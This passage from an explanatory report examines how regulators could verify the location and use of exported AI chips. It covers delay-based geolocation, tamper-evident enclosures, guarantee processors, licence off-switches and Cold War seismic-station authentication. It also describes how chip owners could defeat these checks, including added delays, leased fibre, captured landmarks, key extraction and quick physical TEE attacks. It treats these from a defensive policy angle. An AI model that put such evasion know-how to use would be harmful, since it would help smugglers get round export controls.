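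Engineers can shrink the circles by having the landmarks time messages to one another over known distances, which shows how far a message usually travels in a given time. The implementation plan proposes using a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed distances. This makes the estimates more useful, but they no longer rest on a physical limit. About one honest measurement in twenty would come from further away than the curve allows, and an owner could deliberately exceed the curve by using an unusually fast line.

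### Ruling out a country

Finding a chip that could be anywhere requires good measurements in every direction. An export regulator can ask only for proof that the chip is not in a restricted country, and one quick reply to one well-placed landmark is enough. Brass and Aarne illustrate this with real delay data and two imaginary chips, both sold to a Japanese company. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. One chip is in Tokyo, where the one-way delay to Osaka averages 4.665 ms, so it can be at most 933 km from the landmark. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes part of North Korea but none of China. Brass and Aarne think it extremely unlikely that a chip in North Korea could reach Osaka so quickly, because the country is poorly connected.

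The buyer has resold the other chip to a Chinese company, which runs it in Shanghai. The delay is now 24.24 ms, which gives the circle a radius of 4,848 km. The circle covers most of China, but also Japan and many other places, so the measurement does not prove that the chip is in China. But it also does not prove that the chip is somewhere permitted, which gives the regulator grounds to investigate.

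The burden of proof therefore falls on the owner, which removes most of the benefit of slowing the reply down. A regulator can set a time limit for each landmark. If R is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory, a chip passes only if its round-trip time is below 2R/v. The nearest part of China to Osaka is the corner where it meets Russia and North Korea, about 960 km away, so the limit is 9.6 ms at the speed of light in fibre. The Tokyo chip passes narrowly with 9.33 ms.

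If the limit is calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum, it falls to 6.4 ms, and the honest Tokyo chip fails. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, and a direct fibre would bring the reply back in about 4 ms, but the actual route takes more than twice that. Brass and Aarne tried the vacuum speed on a moderate number of real delays and thought it might fail honest chips more than half the time. If half of the honest chips fail and 1% of all chips are in China, a chip that fails has only about a 2% chance of being in China, which is too low for a regulator to act on.

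Repeating the measurement removes some of these false alarms. The landmark can send, for example, 20 challenges in a row and keep the fastest reply. Congestion can slow a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so the extra attempts help honest owners pass without helping an owner in Shanghai. The implementation plan would also compare results over hours or days before flagging a chip.

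Repeating the measurement does not help when the route is slow. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A landmark in Seoul would get much the same misleading figure for a chip in Shanghai however many times it took the measurement. An honest chip on such a route needs a closer landmark.

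### What an owner can do to the timing

The easiest way for an owner to mislead a verifier about a chip's location is to delay its replies. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Dude, where's that IP?*, a 2010 study by Gill, Ganjali and colleagues. They collected real delays between 50 research computers, treating each in turn as the target and the other 49 as landmarks. They then simulated 2,500 attempts to mislead a verifier, trying to make each target appear at 50 false locations by adding a different delay for each landmark. The simulated verifier used calibrated circles and took the centre of their overlap as the target's location.

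The attack was imprecise. Within North America, the calculated location typically missed the intended one by 1,143 km, or by 671 km if the attacker knew how the landmarks were calibrated. Adding delay could also make the attack detectable, since it can only enlarge the circles and so their overlap. A verifier that rejected any result with an overlap larger than a million square kilometres, about the size of Texas and California together, would still have accepted 36% of the forgeries, and 74% of those that tried to move the target less than 1,000 km. Brass and Aarne cite the 74% as the chance of shifting a chip's apparent position by up to 1,000 km undetected. However, the median error was about 700 metres for every kilometre attempted, so an undetected forgery often put the target far from where the attacker wanted it.

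The study also explains why added delay does not defeat a hard limit. If the landmarks are inside a region, an attacker outside it cannot make a target appear inside, because that would require faster replies. Delay therefore mainly helps an owner who wants to leave the verifier unsure, for instance about whether a chip is in Kaliningrad, Russia, or about 100 km away in Gdańsk, Poland. The owner gains nothing if an uncertain result counts as a failure. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) similarly argues that a chip whose possible location spans the globe would arouse suspicion.

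A faster line is the more serious threat, because it makes a chip seem nearer than it is. Companies lease out unused "dark" fibre, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a strand from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Even the higher figure is only $1.4 million a year, which the owner of a thousand chips worth $40 million in total could afford.

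How much the leased line helps the chip's owner depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a perfectly straight fibre would cut the one-way delay from 24 ms to 6.8 ms. An estimate calibrated to ordinary internet delays could then place the chip far too close to Japan. The line would still be too slow for a hard limit based on fibre speed, which allows 4.8 ms each way, because the line is itself fibre. To meet that limit, the owner would need radio, lasers or a hollow fibre that carries light through air, any of which could in principle cover the distance in about 4.5 ms. Only a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is safe against all of these, but it causes more false alarms. Brass and Aarne would start with the fibre speed and switch to the vacuum speed if such links became a real concern.

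Brass and Aarne also suggest tracing the route a message takes, to expose private lines. But in tests, Gill and colleagues found that locating methods are easier to fool when they use the routers along the path as well as the delay, because an owner with a large network can invent routers inside it. In theory, an owner whose network connects to the internet at three widely separated points can make a target appear anywhere. A traced route is therefore good evidence only for the part outside the owner's network.

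Relaying messages through a machine in a permitted country achieves little by itself, because the reply must carry the signature of one particular chip and the relay lengthens the journey to that chip. A second chip in the permitted country cannot answer for the first, because it has a different key. The relay becomes dangerous when the chip has no key to check, or when the owner has extracted the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising a chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key, and reports re-identifying chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

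*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a similar idea for customers who rent a processor and have no access to its key. A program measures how long each part of the processor takes to reach different regions of memory. On one chip, the pattern of these times hardly changed during six hours of heavy use. That stability makes the pattern a good identifier, but it also lets a dishonest provider record it once and replay it later, unless the customer can ensure that the chip measures it afresh.

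The remaining attack is to take control of a landmark. An owner who does this can have it report whatever times suit him, and needs no fast line. *ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for checking where a cloud company keeps its customers' backup copies, with protected processor enclaves at both ends of the measurement. According to Brass and Aarne, the paper showed that an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. A regulator who clears a chip on one quick reply is more exposed, since a single captured landmark could then clear any number of chips. Requiring two landmarks to agree would prevent this, but honest owners would then need two near their chips. Landmarks inside the restricted country would make the estimates more precise, but its intelligence services could get physical access to them, so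 a regulator might do better to keep them out.

If the chip itself checks whether it is in a permitted place, for example so that it can shut down elsewhere, the danger is instead that its owner will imitate the landmarks. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that an owner could set up imitation Google servers inside a private data centre, and the chip would calculate that it was 5 ms from the real ones. The chip and the landmarks therefore have to prove their identities to each other.

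### Landmarks and registries

A landmark close to the chip tightens the limit and shortens the honest reply time, so a fast line can make less difference. Alpay and Alpay's measurements show how much the number and position of landmarks matter. They first timed messages between 30 public servers and a rented machine said to be in Sofia. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and they could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik by timing alone.

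Alpay and Alpay then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time messages to a rented Nvidia B200. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the chip was within 79 km of it. Together, 168 devices placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. For an older V100 with no device so close, the result was 270 km. They discarded one more device, which had reported a physically impossible time, evidently because its registered position was wrong. They claim only that the method works when the provider cooperates. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a tool for checking the location of cloud machines, achieved errors as small as 22.1 km when the provider misstated the location.

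Brass and Aarne thought several dozen landmarks would be enough to rule out restricted countries. A few would do for each of the Americas, Africa, Australia and western Europe, and most of the rest would go to East Asia, Southeast Asia and eastern Europe, where a landmark might cover only one city. At their tentative prices, 50 servers would cost between $175,000 and $475,000 in the first year, and they estimated that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million for several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) allow up to $1 million for the chip software alone and a further $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark figure matches the estimate in Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even $12.5 million is the price of only about 300 chips at $40,000 each, so cost is not a strong objection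 to the method.

The software exists in a simple form. According to Transformer, a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier may not need to build its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such software checks as feasible in the near term, but says versions with strongly tamper-resistant hardware still need research.

Adding landmarks does not solve every border problem. Suppose a landmark in Gdańsk is 100 km from the nearest Russian territory. To pass, a chip must reply within 1 ms if signals are assumed to travel at fibre speed, or within 0.67 ms if they are assumed to travel at vacuum speed. Signing the reply could use up much of that time. In such places, a regulator may have to add signed satellite positioning or a visit.

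A central registry of each chip's serial number, owner and expected location would make false locations harder to sustain. A smuggler would have to make a chip appear at its registered site, rather than just anywhere outside China. Brass and Aarne expect that smugglers would then have to buy chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of where they meant to use them. A buyer in South Africa with chips registered in Canada would have to keep up a different false delay for each landmark. The registry would also show which chips had never reported. Its weak point is resale abroad, which Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government and reseller would help to record.

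A registry also lets the regulator follow up when a chip fails the timing test. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS could ask owners to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An honest owner whose chip failed because of a bad internet route could clear up the doubt that way. The timing test can also catch some things that visiting inspectors miss. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with copied labels and serial numbers. Such replicas would fail the timing test because they cannot sign a landmark's challenge.

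Timing a chip's replies works only if the chip is running and connected, and smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. The regulator learns of such a diversion only when the chip fails to report from its registered site, so owners need to be given a deadline for the first report and required to explain any later silence.

### Proving a position without a secret

The delay method relies on the chip's key, and a theorem in cryptography explains why it needs a key or other secret. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves that without one, a party cannot prove where it is if several cheats work together, however many verifiers there are and whatever mathematics the protocol uses.

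Suppose two verifiers are 1,200 km apart and a party claims to be exactly halfway between them. Each verifier sends half of a puzzle at the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond. The halves meet at the midpoint after 2 ms. An honest party there combines them and sends the answer to both verifiers, which receive it 4 ms after the start.

Now suppose nobody is at the midpoint, but there are two accomplices, one 300 km from each verifier. After 1 ms, each accomplice receives the half sent by the nearer verifier, keeps a copy and forwards it to the other accomplice. The forwarded halves travel 600 km and arrive at 3 ms. Each accomplice can then solve the puzzle and send the answer to the nearer verifier, which receives it at 4 ms, exactly when an honest answer would have arrived. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because the accomplices can do anything that an honest party at the midpoint could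 do.

Chandran and colleagues also showed that secure positioning becomes possible under a further assumption, for example that the verifiers can broadcast more data than the accomplices can capture and store. The AI chip schemes instead assume that only the chip holds its key. The accomplices then cannot produce the signature, and the upper limit on the chip's distance from each landmark is secure if it is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum. If the owner extracts the key, two accomplices are no longer needed, because one rented computer beside the landmark can use a copy of the key to answer on the chip's behalf.

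Around 2010 physicists and cryptographers hoped that quantum mechanics would get round the theorem, because the accomplices have to copy each half of the puzzle and no one can copy an unknown quantum state. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2011) showed that accomplices can still break any such protocol if they have prepared enough entangled particles, whose linked properties let them act together without copying the message. It also proved that secure protocols exist if the accomplices share no entanglement.

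No quantum protocol is secure against cheats with unlimited entanglement, but the general attack needs an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the quantum message. The security of quantum proposals therefore depends on how much entanglement the cheats have. Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman (2022) describe a protocol in which the honest party handles a single quantum particle and a string of ordinary data, and the number of entangled particles the cheats need grows with the length of the string. The verifier can therefore make cheating harder by using a longer string, without requiring the honest party to have better quantum equipment.

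None of this is close to being used in a data centre. Ordinary fibre absorbs light, and only about one photon in a hundred million would survive the 400 km from Osaka to Tokyo. A quantum protocol would also show only that somebody at the claimed place had answered. To show that a particular chip was there, the verifier would still need a key or some other feature of the chip that its owner could not copy.

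## Chips built to withstand attack by their owners

The remote checks described so far fail if the owner extracts the chip's secret key. He has the chip on his own premises and can work on it for as long as he likes, with whatever tools he can afford. Designers have proposed several protections, from recognising each chip by its physical quirks to building thousands of locks into its circuits. Designers disagree about how much protection is worth having, largely because they assume different kinds of owner.

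### What a chip can prove about itself

Manufacturers developed the protection in current chips for companies that rent machines in someone else's data centre and don't want the operator to read their data. This protection, called confidential computing, relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the operator's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on a recent server. The main processor sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never has. The AI chip starts in a matching confidential mode and encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor and other AI chips.

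The customer checks all this through attestation, the kind of signed statement that Nvidia's location software uses to check firmware. At launch, the main processor computes a digest of the software it has loaded, which would change if the software were altered, and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The AI chip signs a report on its own state. The keys for the session are released only after both statements pass the check. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia's system needs a main processor with similar protection, such as Intel's or AMD's.

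Regulators could use attestation to learn what a chip has been computing. A developer could prove that it had run a particular safety test, or stayed below a limit on total computation, without revealing the model. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends attestation to a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* was therefore out of date when it described the technology in April 2026 as limited to single AI chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could in principle give similar assurance with no special hardware, but IFP, an American think tank, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

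### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed

Confidential computing protects a workload from the operator's software, but not from an operator who opens the server. This is a reasonable compromise in a commercial cloud, because the large providers guard their buildings and would lose business if they attacked their customers. Verification can't rely on the guards, because they work for the party under inspection.

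In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that require physical access to a server. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail cost about the same, took about 15 minutes and worked on newer Intel machines. The researchers used a stolen key to sign a report full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. They told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks Nvidia's attestation, which depends on the main processor. A job could therefore run on an AI chip without protection while the customer saw a valid attestation.

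Intel (2025) replied that it still considered physical attacks of this type out of scope, and AMD took the same position. According to the forum post, no update can repair the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware. Researchers who build on attestation often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models, for example, excludes both physical attacks and the swapping of AI chips.

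Some attacks do not require opening the server. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key to stop a machine with old, vulnerable firmware from passing as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind these keys from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips, using only software. The Hacker News (2026) describes another attack, DDRop, that works against both Intel's and AMD's systems.

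TEE.fail took its keys from the main processor, not the AI chip. This is serious for a regulator who wants to know what a chip has computed, but less so for one who only wants its location, because a landmark can require the AI chip's own signature. However, Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its system to resist advanced physical attacks, and that a laboratory equipped to examine faulty chips might be able to extract that chip's key too.

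Cloud companies are responding by having operators vouch for their own facilities. Under an Intel scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. This helps if the inspected party is a tenant, such as an AI company that rents chips from a cloud provider and never has physical access to them. The scheme is useless for inspecting the operator, which would be vouching for itself.

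### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead of relying on the key. Earlier researchers had used such differences to recognise people's devices on the web, as *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) describes. In Tee and Happel's program, the chip's many computing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip, and the program records it as a fingerprint.

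To prevent an owner from replaying a recorded fingerprint, the program produces a different fingerprint for each seed, a number that determines which parts of the chip take part and how long each waits. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send one of the unused seeds and compare the reply with the fingerprint stored for that seed.

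Researchers tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

The test was also easier than the real task. The program chose the closest match from 24 known chips, which always included the right one. A regulator would have to decide whether a reply came from the claimed chip or from an imitation, which requires a threshold for rejecting poor matches. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same chip occasionally differ a lot, so a strict threshold would reject some genuine chips. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether a fingerprint survives transport,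 a restart or a change of temperature.

Timing is a bigger problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas the delay method works in milliseconds. The 1,360 km between Osaka and Shanghai add only 13.6 ms to a round trip by fibre, less than half a per cent of the running time. An owner who made the program run half a per cent faster could hide the whole distance, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that overclocking (raising the chip's clock speed) could give an owner that margin. Until someone finds a much faster fingerprint, the method can show that a particular chip is switched on and answering, but not which country it is in.

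The stored fingerprints would also take the manufacturer nearly 12 hours per chip to make, because a daily check for five years needs 1,825 seeds and each seed needs eight runs. Anyone who stole the records could answer the checks in place of the chips. With ordinary signatures, the regulator holds only public keys, which a thief couldn't use to forge a signature.

The method is meant to work against a covertly adversarial owner with a laboratory that can extract keys. It needs no new hardware, but it requires the manufacturer's records and a network of landmarks, and so far it is only a proof of concept. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a less demanding fingerprint based on how a chip rounds its arithmetic. This fingerprint can show that an owner is using the right model of chip, but it cannot distinguish one H200 from another.

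### Seals and inspectors

If the owner can extract the key, a verifier can still try to detect the extraction. CNAS therefore regarded tamper-evident chips as a promising and relatively feasible next step. Like fingerprinting, tamper evidence is a measure against covert adversaries.

TEE.fail, one of the attacks of 2025, defeats an AI chip's attestation through the main processor, so an owner could carry it out without breaking a seal around the AI chip alone. The seal would have to cover the main processor and its memory as well, or the verifier would have to do without the processor's signatures. A larger enclosure contains more parts that need replacing, so honest owners would have to open it more often, preferably with an inspector present to reseal it.

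The seals also need a register that links each key to a particular server. Suppose an owner has 12,500 servers. If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine key, the owner can open one server and use its key to forge reports for all of them, and 100 random inspections have only a 0.8% chance of including the opened server. If the verifier accepts each key only for its registered server, an owner who wants to falsify a tenth of the reports must open 1,250 servers, and 100 inspections will almost certainly include at least one of them.

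Seals are useless against attacks that need only software, like the one on AMD's Milan chips. The manufacturer would have to eliminate the flaws that allow such attacks before an intact seal could be good evidence that the key was safe. According to a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, an adversary with enough time can also image a chip and pull secrets from it. Inspectors therefore have to come often enough to limit that time.

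*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as possible today, though labour-intensive. Researchers still consider the enclosures for AI chips to be in development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites work on them by Happel, the co-author of the fingerprint study.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines an enclosure with a second processor that monitors the AI chip. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a "guarantee processor" placed between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. It can count the chip's operations,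 combine the count with those of other chips and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X operations", without revealing the exact number or the model. Its design would be open source, so that rival states could check it for hidden functions.

The enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect an intrusion, they erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the statements. The AI chip still works, but the owner can no longer use it to prove anything. The designers can also have the enclosure permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses in it. They keep the sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

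Whether a chip needs to be disabled when its owner tampers with it depends on what the owner has to prove. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the study, that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for statements about past use. If an owner breaks it open in June, an inspector who found it intact in May can still rely on what the guarantee processor signed before that inspection. Tamper evidence is not enough for promises about future use, because the owner could make one and later remove the processor. For these promises, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that disables the chip before the owner can get around the rules. They intend it for overt adversaries, and Petrie and colleagues mention terrorist groups that do not care about punishment and powerful states that can withstand it.

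A permanent response makes false alarms very expensive. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners might normally accept an extra 1% to 2% in costs. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, one per enclosure every ten years, an owner of 10,000 chips in separate enclosures would lose 1,000 a year, worth $40 million. To keep the loss to 1% of the chips over five years, each enclosure could have only one false alarm every 500 years. If several AI chips share an enclosure, which the design allows, one false alarm destroys all of them. Erasing the keys without blowing the fuses would be much cheaper, provided that the manufacturer could install new keys after an investigation.

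The enclosure must also fit into standard server racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, lists unsolved problems in securing high-performance chips and also describes monitoring the network from outside the chip. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if a guarantee processor handled all its traffic. It adds that a single processor is easier to protect than many scattered circuits, but that an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. A manufacturer could also compromise the processor before it leaves the factory. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) raises this problem for any system that puts its security functions in one component. A flexHEG chip would therefore need a supply chain that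 every party to the agreement could monitor.

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would be the most secure option and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. They wanted flexHEG chips in large data centres by 2027, so they also suggest replacing the network card on existing servers with a guarantee processor. Other companies might be able to do this without the chip manufacturer's help, but an attacker could separate the card from the AI chip more easily.

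Progress has been slower than the designers hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a concerted effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

### Licences that expire

Operating licences are simpler. The chip stops unless someone with authority regularly renews its permission to run. CNAS proposed a security module on each chip that would require a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. In a variant from RAND, a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers must pay to unlock, so the idea has a commercial precedent. An early version for AI chips might need only a firmware update, but an attacker would then have only one mechanism to defeat.

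*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a minor but essential function such as addition or data routing. A block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it, and the block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops doing its job, so the chip's calculations come out wrong. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The authority has to disable chips by withholding permission because nobody can send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded room.

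The main version of this design removes the weak point of the remote checks because the chip holds no secret. Each block checks signatures using only the authority's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit. An attacker who read every transistor still could not issue a licence. They would instead have to disable most of the blocks one by one without damaging the functions those blocks control.

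Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks this budget is too tight once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the circuit or measure its power use. The objection is fair, but blocks three times as large would still take up only about 1.5% of the chip.

Petrie's design, intended mainly to withstand a covert billion-dollar project, moves much of the risk from the chip to the licensing authority. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several countries, using a different key for each batch of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. The authority would also have to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, based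 on his figures of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day per block. If the service failed for longer than the licences lasted, every chip would stop, so he suggests making licences valid for days.

A licence does not show where a chip is or what it is computing, so the authority has to use other evidence to decide whether to renew it. It could refuse renewal if the chip had failed its location check or missed an inspection. This makes other checks more effective against owners who do not fear punishment, because they would lose the use of the chip if a report were missing. Ansari places off-switches in the "requires R&D" category as well.

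### How far to go

CNAS wanted to introduce these protections in stages. Exported chips would first receive licences through firmware updates, and tamper-evident and then tamper-proof hardware would follow. It also wanted a public prize for finding flaws in current chips, and it wanted export permissions to depend on a chip's security features. In January 2024, it estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari, who cites the same research, adds another four years for the chips to become widespread.

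The lower estimate's period ended in July 2025 and the upper one's will end in January 2028, but both depended on the leading firms working on the problem. Those firms have since delivered mostly confidential computing for larger groups of chips, which cloud customers want, and Nvidia's location software. Neither protects much against an owner with tools. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, secure chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, based on CNAS's estimate and Ansari's addition.

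Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies 20 mechanisms, and the ones a treaty would need most, such as off-switches and counters for a chip's operations, are among the least mature. Against states, Ansari asks only that tampering leave evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. Inspectors could find traces by cutting open sample chips or comparing them with a registry, and Ansari relies on the cost of attacking chips one at a time to keep even a state from tampering with thousands.

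The point about cost holds for attacks on the tiny circuits inside a modern chip, but not for the attacks of 2025. At 15 minutes per server, 50 technicians could work through 12,500 servers, containing 100,000 AI chips, in about 63 hours. Tamper-evidence is therefore a sensible standard for states only after manufacturers have fixed the flaws that allow quick attacks, and some current servers will remain vulnerable for as long as they run.

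Evidence of tampering also fails to deter an owner who does not fear discovery. If he is poor, like the shell company with no backer, even a firmware licence might stop him, so CNAS's first stage would do more against him than its second.

A state that decides to leave a treaty is much harder to stop. Suppose it holds 100,000 tamper-evident chips. It could announce its withdrawal, break the seals and start training the same week, and inspectors would learn nothing new from the broken seals. If the enclosures instead destroyed the chips when breached, the state would first have to learn how to open them safely. It might sacrifice 1,000 chips, worth $40 million, to develop a method. If each of the remaining 99,000 then took a skilled team one day, 100 teams would need 2.7 years and 1,000 teams about 14 weeks. This delay is worth paying for if the state could otherwise gain a decisive lead before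 its rivals reacted.

A seller can put an off-switch in exported chips without the buyer's agreement, as long as the buyer has no other supplier. Ansari warns that this advantage may not last, because it depends on a few firms, above all TSMC in Taiwan, making nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its reliance on them. A state that makes its own chips would have to agree to hardware that disables them if it leaves the treaty, and the governments most likely to leave have the most reason to refuse.

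## Seismic stations on the other side's territory

In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened formal talks on banning all nuclear tests. The Americans planned to monitor the ban with unattended seismic stations on Soviet soil, and they needed Soviet agreement to the hardware. The Soviet Union would control the land around every station, so the Americans had to assume that it would falsify the records if it could. The Soviets had to assume that a sealed American box would send home more than seismic data. Over nearly two decades, Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out how both sides could trust the same data.

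### A sealed package down a borehole

Stations outside the Soviet Union could have missed the tests a cheater would choose. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), detecting small explosions, or those set off in a cavity to muffle them, requires stations 100 to 1,000 km apart. Covering the Soviet Union's 22 million square kilometres on a square grid would have taken about 22 stations at the widest spacing and 2,200 at the closest.

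Sandia built a station for this purpose, the National Seismic Station, in less than 18 months. It ran for about a year on two 2,000-litre tanks of propane. The circuits that authenticated the data were in a package down a borehole, close to the seismometers. The package was tamper-responding, meaning that it destroyed its keys if anyone tried to raise it. A radiation shield kept intruders from probing the circuits to read the keys. The keys also changed automatically, and the package held enough for several years.

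*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a version in which the seismometers sit in a steel tube and the installers fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers can then detect tampering, because if they can pick up a distant explosion, they will also record someone drilling next to them. Inspectors could also make surprise visits.

A host that attacked such a package would disable the station but would not learn how to imitate it. The station authenticated its data in one-second blocks, so the verifier would detect the attack at the first missing or altered block. This suited a covert adversary like the Soviet Union, which would lose the treaty and give the United States a reason to resume testing if it were caught.

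The borehole did not stop the host from muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes that the sensors work and deals only with cheating by altering, forging or replaying the data. The possibility of muffling also suggests that the data needed only enough protection to make forgery harder than digging the cavity. Beyond that point, a rational cheat would dig the cavity, and stronger cryptography would have added little security.

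The talks stopped in 1980, before any of these stations had gone into the Soviet Union. Sandia National Laboratories instead deployed a test network in 1981 and 1982 to see how the equipment held up over the long term, according to *Sandia's FACT Site*. American and Soviet scientists later set up stations near each other's test sites in an unofficial project, covered in October 1987 by the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. The hosts had invited their visitors and wanted to show that monitoring was possible, so the project was close to the cooperative case and is weak evidence of how the sealed package would have fared.

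### From one secret key to several signers

The simplest way to authenticate the data uses one secret key, which the verifier shares with the sealed package. The package runs each block of data through a calculation that depends on the key and sends the result, called an authenticator, with the data. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. The package sends the data unencrypted, so the host can read them at once.

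A host without the key can forge a message only by guessing. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives a variant in which the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver accepts only messages that end in 16 zeros when decrypted. A host that picks 64 bits at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, and faking an hour of one-second blocks would take 3,600 correct guesses in a row.

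This deals with the verifier's distrust but not the host's. To the host, the authenticator is a string of random-looking digits that might be a check on the data or a secret message. The host could find out which if it had the key, but then it could also forge messages. In Simmons's compromise, the verifier hands over each key once the package stops using it, and the host checks the old messages. If the key changes once a day, the host may not discover a hidden message until a day after the message has left the country. Simmons thought this delay could be an unacceptable risk.

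Public-key cryptography removes the delay. The package signs each message with a private key, and the host receives the matching public key in advance. Before releasing a message, the host can confirm that it contains only the expected data. The host still cannot forge messages, because the public key can only check signatures. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the designers chose a public-key method, RSA, partly because neither side trusted any third party and partly because a station produced about 100 million bits a day, or some 1,200 a second.

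But somebody has to create the private key. If the Americans created it, they could forge the record of a Soviet test that never happened. Either side could also disown a genuine record by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged the signature. So the designers wanted the package to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held the key.

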